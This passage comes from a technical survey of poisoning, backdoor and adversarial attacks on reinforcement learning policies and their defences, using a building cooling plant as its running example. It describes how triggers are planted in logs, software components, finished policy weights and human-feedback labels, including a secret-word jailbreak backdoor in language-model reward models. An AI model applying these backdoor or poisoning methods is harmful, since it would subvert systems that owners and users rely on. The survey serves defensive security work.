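An attacker who can edit only the logs may still succeed. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) altered up to 5% of a fixed log. For the plant, 5% would be 15,768 records. Their trigger sets one reading to a high but ordinary value that doesn't fit the related readings. At the plant, this might be a heavy electrical load on a day with little demand for cooling.

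Zhao and colleagues pair the trigger with a harmful action similar to those already in the log, and give that action a high reward. Conservative methods lower the values of unfamiliar actions, so they are unlikely to reject this one. The paper reports high attack success against such methods on simulated walking, running and hopping robots. A conservative method chosen because the logs are narrow therefore can't be relied on to protect against forged data.

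### Backdoors in components and finished policies

An owner can also get a backdoor from the software itself. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents two such attacks. One of them, TrojanentRL, hides malicious code in the rollout buffer, the component that holds recent experience until the next policy update. The code corrupts the experience before the learner uses it. Retraining from scratch does not help if the owner keeps the same component, because the new policy also learns from corrupted experience.

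InfrectroRL changes some of the weights of a finished policy, which takes only minutes of computing. It needs no training data, so an owner could check every record in the log and find nothing wrong. An attacker can edit the weights of any neural network, so this exposure is not specific to reinforcement learning.

Vyas and colleagues compared their attacks with TrojDRL and BadRL on six Atari games.

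| Attack | Attack success | Normal performance, relative to a clean agent |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 26.8% to 100% | 76.2% to 98.7% |
| BadRL | 49.8% to 100% | 75.6% to 99.7% |
| TrojanentRL | 23.5% to 100% | 75.8% to 100% |
| InfrectroRL | 99.3% to 100% | 85.2% to 100% |

InfrectroRL was the most consistent, but on two of the games it lowered the policy's normal performance by more than 12%, enough for a careful acceptance test to detect. TrojanentRL was about as erratic as TrojDRL.

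TrojDRL's success rate on the game Breakout was 26.9% in these tests but 99.8% in those of Rathbun and colleagues. The two teams used different training set-ups, so an owner can't treat a published success rate as a fixed property of an attack. Breakout has four actions, so a random policy would pick the target action about 25% of the time. The trigger still reduced TrojDRL's return on Breakout by 53%, which shows that a backdoor can do serious damage even if it rarely produces the intended action.

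### A test on a physical robot

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations in which the attacker controls everything the agent observes. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested backdoors on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser range finder. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, and the target behaviours were turning left, turning right, stopping and driving straight ahead, towards obstacles.

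The attacker could change what the camera saw but not the laser readings, which differed on every run, so the policy never received quite the same triggered input twice. Huang and colleagues designed an attack called DGBA for this situation. It uses an image generator to produce many variants of the patch during training and inserts them at the steps that influence the policy most. They trained each policy in a simulator with 5% of the data poisoned, then ran it on the robot. The table gives the results for PPO.

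| Attack | Reached the goal without the patch | Showed the target behaviour with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets, which had succeeded every time in its own simulations, worked in about one run in five, but DGBA shows that an attacker can overcome much of the difficulty. DGBA's success rate fell to 43.4% when a single fixed patch replaced the variants. Raising the poisoned share to 15% increased its success rate to 89.4% but reduced normal performance to 81.6%. With 5% poisoned, the robot reached its goal only two percentage points less often than with a clean policy. Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss a difference that small, since it could be due to chance even with 200 runs of each policy.

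Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only insert triggers into a small part of the training data. However, their procedure also makes separate updates that push the policy towards the target behaviour whenever a trigger is present. Someone who only supplied data could not make these updates, so the experiment is better evidence about a dishonest training contractor than about a contaminated data set.

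### Poisoned human feedback

Language models often learn from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. An annotator who gives false preferences therefore alters the reward that the language model is trained on.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the one-state example. If 70% of honest annotators prefer the safer of two answers, an attacker must reverse more than 20% of all the labels on that comparison to change the majority. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a secret word to some prompts and always prefers the harmful answer to those prompts. No honest labels contradict this pattern, so the attacker doesn't have to overturn a majority.

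Rando and Tramèr tested this attack on models of up to 13 billion parameters in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). With 0.5% of the labels poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmful answer fell from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. But the attacker had to poison about 5% of the labels for the backdoor to persist through reinforcement learning into the finished language model. One dishonest annotator in twenty could poison that many, as could a single contractor who did a large share of the labelling. The results do not show how much poisoning larger or more recent models would require.

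Attacking an open feedback channel takes less organisation. Li, Zhang and Wu cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016 a group of users manipulated it into producing racist messages. Tay did not use the training process described above, so the incident is evidence about the risk of learning from the public rather than about reward models.

### How realistic the assumed access is

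The most successful training-time attacks require a great deal of access. For SleeperNets, the attacker must have broken into the training machine and be able to rewrite observations and rewards after every episode. Vyas and colleagues consider such requirements impractical outside academic research, because the attacker must get into a secure training system, understand private code and avoid detection. *BAFFLE* (2022), which studies backdoors in logged data, also describes the access needed for online attacks as hard to obtain. An intruder with that much control could instead replace the finished policy.

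These objections are strongest when the owner trains the policy on an isolated machine. They are much weaker when the owner outsources training, because the contractor then has full access without breaking in. Kiourti and colleagues considered this case from the start. The attacks that Vyas and colleagues propose need no access to the owner's machines either, but the owner must install a compromised component or download a compromised policy. Attackers have used this route against other software. For example, a malicious package called torchtriton reached users of the machine-learning library PyTorch because the installer gave it precedence over the genuine package, although that incident did not involve a backdoored policy.

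A backdoor also requires the attacker to present the trigger after the policy is deployed. Anyone who can enter the room can put a patch on the floor in front of a robot. At the plant, someone who can send false readings over the control network may be able to change the setpoints directly, and would then not need a backdoor. An outdoor thermometer is easier to reach, and a heater could be enough to produce a trigger that depends on its reading.

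The main risks to the plant's owner are logs or policies from other buildings, unreviewed software components, and contractors who control the training. Training in-house on the plant's own logs removes much of this risk if the owner also checks the software. It does not protect against a dishonest employee or a tampered meter, and every tenant can still submit comfort votes, as the system intends.

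## Finding and limiting the damage of poisoned data

The owner of the cooling plant has the best chance of catching a tampered meter before training, when there is still time to compare its readings with another source.

### Checking the data before training

The owner should first list everyone who can write rewards or logs and reduce each person's access to what the job needs. For example, a contractor who collects meter readings needs to add records but not edit old ones. The logging system can also compute a hash of each record on arrival and store it where the database staff have no write access. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a digit of the record. Each record should also include its provenance (the sensor, software version and account that produced it) so that the owner knows which records to discard if a meter later proves faulty.

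Downloaded policies need similar checks. Vyas and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter a published policy and upload it again under a similar name, so the owner should compare the file's hash with the original publisher's.

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a record since it arrived, but the original reading may still have been false. The owner needs an independent measurement to check the reading. In the earlier example, an attacker took $4 off 101 records and made a $4.40 setting look cheaper than a $4.00 one. The false savings total $404, against about $1.26 million in electricity costs over the three years of logs, so comparing the log's total with the utility's invoices would miss the attack. A second meter on the chillers would expose it, because the log would show $0.40 for an interval that cost $4.40.

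A more careful attacker could take 41 cents off all 1,000 records of that setting, so that no single record looks absurd. To detect this, the owner should average the difference between the two meters separately for each setting. If the meters normally disagree at random by about 20 cents an interval, the average over 1,000 records should be within about a cent of zero, so an average of 41 cents would stand out. This works only if the attacker doesn't control both meters.

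Some poisoning leaves every record accurate, so neither hashes nor a second meter would detect it. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls another agent in the victim's environment and changes that agent's behaviour while the victim learns. In the paper's simplest example, the victim earns 1 for matching the other agent's action, 0 for a mismatch and r for doing nothing. If the other agent starts choosing at random between two actions, matching earns only 0.5 on average, so doing nothing becomes the best choice whenever r is above 0.5. A tenant who controls part of the plant's cooling load could similarly make an economical setting look unreliable. The attack is not always possible, and in the example it fails if r is below 0.5.

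### Limiting the harm during training

If false rewards pass these checks, the training method can still limit their effect. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a steering attack like the one described earlier, which makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts a target policy ahead by a chosen margin. The agent sees only the altered rewards, R̂. It looks for the policy π with the best worst case:

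maximise over π the minimum over R of score(π, R), subject to attack(R) = R̂

The score is the return multiplied by 1 − γ, and the minimum is taken over every reward function R that the attack would have turned into R̂. The agent can work out this set because the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible. If the attacker had to lower an alternative's score, that score ends up below the target's by exactly the margin, so a gap of exactly that size is suspicious.

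In the earlier one-state example, where the two actions earn 1.0 and 0.9, an attacker with a margin of 0.1 swaps the two rewards. From the 0.1 gap between the swapped rewards, the agent infers that the true rewards are 0.9 + α for the first action and 1.0 − α for the second, for some unknown α of zero or more. If it chooses each action half the time, it earns 0.95 on average whatever α is. Favouring the second action could give an arbitrarily low reward, and favouring the first guarantees less than 0.95. An undefended agent would always choose the second action and earn 0.9.

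In general, the defended policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the altered rewards. But the defence can reduce the reward earned when nobody has attacked. If the true rewards were 0.9 and 1.0, the defended agent would earn 0.95 instead of 1.0. The agent must also assume an upper limit on the attacker's margin, and if the real margin is larger, the method returns the attacker's target policy.

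In a test with four states, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's target policy −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03. The paper's caption assigns −0.42 to the altered rewards, apparently by mistake, since the defence would otherwise be worse than no defence. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence by hiding the exact gaps. The plant's averages would have the same problem because they come from noisy records. The method also needs a finite table of states and known transition probabilities, which a model-free learner does not estimate.

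Other defences assume a limit on how much of the data is false. Zhang and colleagues (2021), cited in *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), proposed robust versions of least-squares value iteration, which fits values by regression. The guarantees for these versions apply when rewards and transitions are linear in the chosen features.

The plant's possible loss grows with the fraction of rewards that are corrupted. Its rewards lie between −20 and 0. If a fraction f of each action's rewards is false and the owner rejects values outside that range, each average reward can be wrong by up to 20f, and a value over a horizon of 100 steps can be wrong by up to 2,000f. With 1% of rewards false, that is $20, or 5% of the usual $400. Collecting more data does not reduce this error if the false share stays the same.

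### Certificates from votes and noise

A certificate is a proved bound on how much a policy's action or return can change under stated tampering. To obtain one, Wu and colleagues divide the logged trajectories, which could be days at the plant, into separate partitions. They assign each day using a hash of its contents, so altering one day cannot move another to a different partition. They train a separate policy on each partition, and the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one day affects only one partition, so it changes at most one vote on each action.

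If the winning action has n₁ votes, the runner-up has n₂ and ties go to the winner, the number of changes the vote can tolerate is

K = (n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

Suppose 50 policies vote on the plant's next setting, and 31 choose setting A, 15 choose B and 4 choose others. Then K = (31 − 15)/2 = 8. If an attacker turns eight votes from A to B, the two tie at 23, and A wins the tie. If the attacker turns a ninth, B wins 24 to 22. Editing a day counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, because the edited day may land in a different partition. The certificate therefore covers four edited days. It also applies if the log is already poisoned, so with up to four falsified days the vote still gives the setting that the correct log would have given.

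The main drawback is that each policy has less data to learn from. The plant's 1,095 days would give each of the 50 policies only about 22 days. With 10 partitions, each policy would have about 110 days, but even a unanimous vote could tolerate only five changes. Attackers can also spread their changes across many days. One false record on each of 101 days would alter only 0.03% of the log but reach more than 40 of the 50 partitions, far more than the certificate covers.

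Counting votes over several recent steps can help when the right action changes slowly. Wu and colleagues give an example with six policies that split 3–3 at the current step, so changing one policy's vote would reverse the decision. Over the last seven steps, the same action leads by 36 votes to 6, and the decision can withstand changes to two policies. In their experiments, this method helped on the Atari game Freeway, but counting only the current step was often better on Breakout and a motorway-driving task.

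COPA can also certify a minimum return by searching through every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause. That search requires a deterministic environment, which the weather rules out at the plant. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the restriction by adding random noise to the training updates, a technique from differential privacy. The noise masks the influence of any few records. If returns lie between 0 and b, then

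J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−κ) × (J(clean) − bδ)

Here J is the expected return, and κ and δ limit how much the false records can change the result of training. κ increases with the number of false records the certificate covers. With κ = 0.69 and a negligible δ, the policy keeps at least half its expected return.

On Freeway, the noisy policies' actions tolerated an average of 58.7 poisoned trajectories, compared with 10.1 for COPA, when both methods scored about 16.5. On Breakout, the averages were closer, at 7.6 for the noisy policies and 6.6 for COPA. Noise also lowers normal performance. The Freeway score was 20.1 without noise, and the strongest noise on Breakout cut one algorithm's score from 389 to 103.

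Liu and colleagues also certify that poisoning 7.17% of Freeway's 976 trajectories, about 70 of them, reduces the return by at most half. They give COPA's equivalent as 0.008%, which is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so that comparison means little. Keeping half the return is also a weak guarantee for the plant. If the plant's score is 2,000 minus its discounted cost in dollars, the usual cost of $400 scores 1,600. Half that score corresponds to a cost of $1,200, three times the usual.

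### Why normal tests miss a backdoor

These training methods do not help an owner who buys a finished policy, and ordinary acceptance tests cannot rule out a backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored policy as a competent policy for normal states combined with a failing policy for triggered states. A test without the trigger exercises only the competent policy, so however long it runs, a clean policy that behaves the same way in normal states would produce the same results.

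In tests on the Atari game Pong, a backdoored policy scored 1.00 without the trigger and 0.03 with it. Testing a policy without the trigger may expose a clumsy backdoor that damages normal performance, but it does not rule out a well-made one.

### Searching for triggers and repairing policies

The owner therefore has to look for the trigger or try to disable it. Chen and colleagues compare Plan2Cleanse with four earlier defences: Neural Cleanse, BIRD, Provable Defense and PolicyCleanse. Each relies on a different assumption about the trigger.

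| Method | Assumption about the trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse: reconstruct the trigger, then fine-tune | It is a pattern in a single input | Misses triggers that unfold over time |
| BIRD: remove suspicious network units, then fine-tune | Identifiable units produce the bad behaviour | Can damage useful behaviour |
| Provable Defense: keep only the parts of an input typical of clean data | It looks different from clean inputs | Ordinary-looking triggers may pass |
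| PolicyCleanse: train an opponent to provoke failures, then fine-tune | It is a sequence of actions that lowers reward | Often misses triggers that rarely work |
| Plan2Cleanse: search for failures in a simulator | It lowers reward or causes another failure the owner has defined | Can miss rare triggers |

Pruning and fine-tuning are risky for the plant. Pruning removes units that stay inactive on ordinary days, which may belong to a backdoor or may handle heatwaves. Fine-tuning on clean records is unlikely to change the network's response to a trigger that never appears in them. Vyas and colleagues report that InfrectroRL, their attack on a finished policy's weights, evaded the defences BIRD and SHINE. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published results, even with its official code and advice from its first author.

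Plan2Cleanse treats the detection of backdoor triggers as a planning problem. It simulates possible triggers, such as an opponent's movements or a patch on the screen, and records how much reward the policy loses. It uses tree search to focus on triggers near the most damaging ones found so far. The method needs no access to the policy's weights or training data.

Chen and colleagues tested it on two simulated robot contests, Humanoid and Ant, where the opponent's movements are the trigger. They also used a simulated mobile-phone network with three kinds of backdoor, which responded to their triggers almost always, sometimes or rarely. The table shows how often each method found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes, over 500 random seeds.

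| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Network, responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse reported no triggers in clean policies. Random search did nearly as well as PolicyCleanse on Ant, so that trigger was fairly easy to find by chance. The search failed about a quarter of the time in the last row, which is more relevant to a careful attacker. Repeating the search with new seeds should help, but every run may miss a backdoor that is very hard for the search to reach.

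Plan2Cleanse took an average of 46 simulated steps to find a trigger on Humanoid and 384 on Ant, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. Once the policy is in use, Plan2Cleanse checks for known triggers and replans the policy's action when it detects one. Each replanned action took about 2,000 simulated steps in the robot contests, and 50 steps and about 26 milliseconds in the network. Either would fit easily within the plant's five-minute interval, but the plant has no validated simulator to replan with. If it had one, the owner could plan directly and not use the suspect policy at all.

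The repairs worked unevenly. With the trigger present, replanning raised the Humanoid policy's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean policy won 47.0%, so some of the gain must have come from better play rather than from removing the backdoor. On Ant, the repaired policy won 31.3% of contests, less than PolicyCleanse's 40.3%.

The search also depends on what the owner counts as damage. A backdoor that wears out the chillers without raising the electricity bill or overheating a room would not lower the plant's reward. Chen and colleagues let the owner add other failures to the search, so the plant's engineer should include chiller wear and broken temperature limits.

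Triggers made of ordinary-looking events are the hardest to find. A filter that checks each reading separately would accept the earlier example of a heavy electrical load on a day with little demand for cooling. If each of the plant's 20 sensors has ten levels, there are 19,000 combinations of two readings, few enough to test in a fast simulator. There are about 1.6 billion combinations of five, and sequences of events add more. A 2024 defence by Vyas and others looks for unusual activity inside the network instead of unusual inputs, but it needs the policy's weights and clean data.

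A search of the plant's simulator for high costs would also find heatwaves, which are expensive under any policy, so the engineer should simulate other settings from the same state for each suspicious case. If a different setting would have avoided most of the cost, the policy has a fault that needs investigation, though it may be an ordinary training error rather than a backdoor.

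## Testing a policy against noisy and adversarial inputs

A policy trained on sound data can still act badly when its inputs are slightly wrong. This weakness comes from the way a neural network combines many readings into one decision. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an attacker can target: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. At the cooling plant, observations are the most exposed of these after training, because some sensors are outdoors and the rest share a building network.

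### Faults, random noise and chosen perturbations

A faulty sensor can make one reading badly wrong. Random noise adds a small, independent error to every reading. An adversarial perturbation also adds small errors, but an attacker or tester chooses them together to make the policy act badly. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to each reading that a test allows.

A linear decision shows how much this coordination matters. Suppose the engineer scales each of the plant's 20 readings to run from 0 to 1, and the policy chooses between two settings with the score

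w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

where every weight is +1 or −1. A positive score selects setting A and a negative one selects setting B. The score is currently 0.5, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.05.

If the errors are random and uniform, each has a standard deviation of 0.05/√3, or about 0.029. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total error in the score has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.029, or about 0.13. The margin of 0.5 is nearly four times that, and noise reverses the decision about 3 times in 100,000. An attacker who can also change each reading by at most 0.05 lowers every reading with a weight of +1 and raises every reading with a weight of −1. All of these changes reduce the score, so it falls by 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 and the policy switches to setting B.

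With n inputs, the worst-case perturbation changes the score by nε, while random noise produces a change with a standard deviation of ε√(n/3). The ratio of the first to the second is √(3n), which grows with the number of inputs.

| Inputs | Standard deviation under random noise | Worst-case shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 200 | 0.41 | 10 | 24 |
| 28,224 | 4.8 | 1,411 | 291 |

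The last row is the size of a common Atari input, four frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Making all the weights smaller shrinks both shifts by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. Any weight the network leaves on a useless input gives an attacker another way to move the score, so large inputs carry a risk that the experiments with dummy readings could not have shown.

A policy that passes a noise test may still fail when a sensor is faulty. If one reading with a weight of +1 drops from 0.7 to 0, the score falls by 0.7 and the decision reverses. By contrast, an attacker who can change only ten sensors, by at most 0.05 each, can lower the score to zero but no further.

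### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

A wrong decision at the plant may do no harm for hours, so a test also has to follow what happens afterwards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, (S, A, B, R, p, γ). This adds B to the ordinary decision process, in which R is the reward. B(s) is the set of observations that the adversary may show the policy when the true state is s. It might contain every reading within the sensors' error limits.

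The adversary picks an altered observation ν(s) from B(s), and the policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). The plant then moves to its next state according to p(s′ | s, a), which depends on the true state s. If an altered reading makes a warm tank of water look cold at 2 a.m., the policy may decide not to chill it, leaving it warm at 2 p.m., when the building needs cold water.

For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest possible adversary satisfies

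Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ]

where the sums run over actions a and next states s′. The minimum picks the altered observation that leads to the worst total, including all later costs. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges on the right values, so with a small table an engineer could calculate the worst case exactly. A neural network with 20 continuous inputs requires an approximation.

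This differs from the robust Markov decision process described earlier, where the policy receives the true state. It also differs from ordinary partial observation, where errors have fixed probabilities and are not chosen to serve a goal.

A policy that is optimal on accurate readings can perform very badly when the readings are corrupted. In a three-state example from the same paper, an adversary mixes up the observations so that the optimal policy earns no reward, while a random policy still earns some. There may be no single best policy, because protecting one state can mean a lower reward in another.

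Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, illustrate why the later consequences matter. A traveller can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but in fog a small error about the traveller's position is fatal there and harmless on the wide bridge. Making a policy's actions less sensitive to its inputs would not stop it from preferring the narrow bridge. Running the plant's chilled water just above its minimum temperature is like taking the narrow bridge.

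Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss that the strongest adversary can cause:

largest loss ≤ 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × max |R| × D

D is the total variation distance, the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to the probability of any group of actions. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most $20 per interval, the bound multiplies D by about 396,000, but the plant's total discounted cost cannot exceed $2,000. The bound is therefore informative only if perturbations change the policy's action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. Few useful policies are that insensitive, so the engineer has to attack the policy and measure the damage.

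### Tests from weakest to strongest

The tests differ in strength and in what the tester must know.

| Test | How it chooses the errors | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | At random within the budget | Nothing about the policy |
| One gradient step | Every input moves by ε in the direction that hurts most locally | The weights, or a similar policy to attack instead |
| Repeated gradient steps | Many smaller steps, recalculated each time | The same, and more computing |
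| Selected moments | As above, but only at decisions that matter | Also the policy's action probabilities or values at each step |
| Trained adversary | A second agent learns which errors cause the largest total loss | A simulator and many runs against the policy, but not necessarily its weights |

#### Gradient steps

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, describe their experiments as the first to attack a trained reinforcement learning policy in this way. They used the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as if it were linear near the current input:

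η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the perturbation and J is a loss that grows as the policy moves away from its preferred action. For the linear score above, this single step gives the worst case. They tested policies for four Atari games, trained with three model-free algorithms. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. Deep Q-networks were more vulnerable than the two policy gradient methods.

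Rounding the attacked images to the usual 8 bits per pixel would remove a change of 0.001, so this result shows that the policy is sensitive to tiny changes, not that an attack through a camera is practical. Changing a few pixels by a large amount did even more damage for the same total change. In Pong, the most effective perturbation of this kind added a false ball below the real one.

Huang and colleagues attacked a policy without using its weights, by calculating perturbations on another policy trained for the same game. These perturbations were weaker than those calculated on the target itself, especially if the other policy was trained with a different algorithm, but they still reduced performance significantly in most games. Keeping the plant's policy weights secret would therefore help only a little if an attacker could train a similar policy.

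Repeated gradient steps find stronger perturbations than a single step because the network is nonlinear, so the best direction changes along the way. After each step, the method moves any reading outside the budget back to its limit. The tester must also decide what the steps should make worse. Earlier attacks often used the critic from training to identify harmful changes, but Zhang and colleagues found that this critic could be unreliable. They designed two attacks that don't use it, one of which seeks the largest change in the policy's actions.

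#### Selected moments

An attacker may not be able to alter every reading, and some decisions are not worth attacking. As with poisoned rewards, close decisions are the easiest to reverse, but reversing them reduces the return least. In 2017 Lin and colleagues attacked Atari policies only when they strongly preferred one action to another. This did about as much damage as attacking every step, with roughly a quarter of the alterations. A tester at the plant would concentrate on the hours before a heatwave.

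#### A trained adversary

Gradient-based attacks usually perturb the input to cause a bad action at the current step. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can instead make a change that looks harmless at one step but leads to a large loss later. The adversary observes the true state, chooses a perturbation as its action, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. If the policy is fixed, training the adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It becomes difficult for images, because the adversary would have to choose thousands of pixel changes. Sun and colleagues (2022) addressed this by having the adversary choose a direction in which to mislead the policy, then using the gradient to calculate the pixel changes.

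Nakanishi and colleagues show how much the tests' results can differ. They attacked a policy trained with PPO to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot.

| Test | Return |
|---|---|
| Accurate readings | 5,917 |
| Uniform random noise | 5,674 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 3,447 |
| Adversary trained by reinforcement learning | −128 |

Noise reduced the policy's performance by 4%, gradient steps by 42%, and the trained adversary by 100%. A poorly trained adversary would have caused a much smaller loss, so a policy that withstands one may still fail in the worst case.

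#### Physical robots and current results

Similar failures occur on hardware. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi and colleagues (2024) attacked learned walking controllers that already coped well with sensor noise and pushes. They trained adversaries to produce sequences of small disturbances and found that even state-of-the-art controllers could fail badly, both in simulation and on a real four-legged robot. A controller that survives many random pushes may therefore still fall under a well-chosen sequence of small disturbances.

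Weak tests still make policies look safer than they are. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for an effective attack, including the method, the number of steps and the number of restarts. The search roughly doubled the measured loss on the paper's normalised scale, from 0.497 to 1.034 on 26 Atari games and from 0.319 to 0.682 on 20 control tasks. However, the search could also vary the budget, so these figures do not show the worst case for any one budget. To estimate that, an operator should fix the budget and let the search choose everything else.

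*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of disturbances, with 273 settings that include altered observations, altered actions, delays and changed physics. Methods designed for robustness did better than standard ones on average, but both deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. Methods did not reliably do best against the disturbances they were designed to resist. A supplier's description of a policy as "robust to sensor noise" is therefore no substitute for testing the policy with the sensors it will use.

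### Opponents that change no input

An attacker can also harm a policy without altering any reading. If the policy shares its environment with other agents, one of them can act in ways that the policy observes accurately but responds to badly. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained opponents for simulated contests between humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time against a capable runner, mostly without standing up or trying to block. It fell to the ground in unusual positions, and seeing it made the runner stumble. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won nearly every game. The blocker had trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner.

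These runners were ordinary research policies, but much stronger policies can also be vulnerable, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. Amateurs could beat the adversary. It led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat in time. A strong human player learned the technique and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

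Retraining often stopped the attacks it covered, but not new variations of them. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked a version of KataGo whose developers had trained it on hand-made examples of the ring positions. A newly trained adversary won 91% of games. Another new adversary won 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of training against earlier adversaries.

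KataGo is not purely model-free, because it searches ahead using the exact rules of Go. This accurate model did not prevent the failure, because the search relied on a network to evaluate positions, and its evaluations were wrong for rings of stones.

A large tenant could disturb the plant by switching its servers on and off in a pattern that appears in none of the logs. The meters would still measure the load correctly, so a test that only perturbs readings would not reveal the problem. The engineer should therefore train one adversary that controls sensor errors and another that controls the tenant's load within its contractual limit.

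### Whether world models fare better

A model-based agent learns a model of its environment, called a world model, usually in a compressed internal form. Such an agent might resist bad inputs better than a model-free policy because it can compare a new observation with its prediction.

Some evidence suggests that world-model agents tolerate random sensor errors better than model-free ones. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) reports tests of a world-model agent for vehicles that explore with lidar, a laser range finder. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres reduced the agent's performance by 8%, compared with 23% for SAC and 31% for TD3, which are both model-free methods. Hiding a fifth of the laser beams reduced it by 15%, compared with 32% for SAC and 41% for TD3. The agent's developers made the comparison.

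In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024), the world-model agent DreamerV3 did best at camera navigation with areas of noise. It was also the only agent that had learned to reach random goals by camera alone within 500,000 steps, so its lead may reflect better learning rather than greater resistance to noise.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, also tested four agents of the Dreamer family against chosen perturbations. These perturbations are designed to make the model's inference from the current image differ from its own prediction. The tests used ten robot-arm tasks and ten movement tasks, all controlled from images. Each score below is the average performance over a range of perturbation budgets, where 1 means full performance at every budget.

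| Agent | Arm tasks: random | Arm tasks: chosen | Movement tasks: random | Movement tasks: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.916 | 0.548 | 0.804 | 0.402 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.873 | 0.651 | 0.819 | 0.421 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.930 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.382 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.626 | 0.389 | 0.597 | 0.301 |

On the movement tasks, every agent scored about half as much under chosen perturbations as under random noise. This attack did the most damage in only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, while an attack that lowered the agent's estimate of the current state's value did the most in 32.

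The timing of the attack also mattered. On four movement tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.607 when the attacker altered every image, 0.763 when the attack covered the first half of each run and 0.826 when it covered the second half. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to errors that persist in the agent's memory, but a robot that falls over early also has more time to lose reward, whether or not it has a memory. When the attacker altered only every fourth image, the score rose to 0.959, which suggests that frequent unaltered images let the agent recover.

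The benchmark shows that a world model alone is not a sufficient defence. It cannot establish whether world models are safer than model-free policies, because it includes no model-free agents.

Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) explain part of the reason in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*. The models they study have an encoder, which compresses the image, and a predictor, which predicts what happens next. If small perturbations make the encoder give two different situations the same code, no predictor can distinguish them, however well trained. The same argument applies to a model-free policy whose first layers lose the distinction. The weakness is therefore in learned perception, which both kinds of agent may use.

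An altered input can also make a world model misjudge plans. Rathbun and colleagues changed the starting image so that R2-Dreamer's world model represented a robot arm in the wrong position. They then had the model score one plan suited to the arm's real position and one suited to the false position. With the true image, the right plan scored 18.6 and the wrong one 6.0. With the altered image, they scored 2.6 and 11.1. The attack reversed the ranking in 90% of samples on this task, and in 63% and 77% on two others. An operator who used the same model to choose and check plans would therefore not detect the error.

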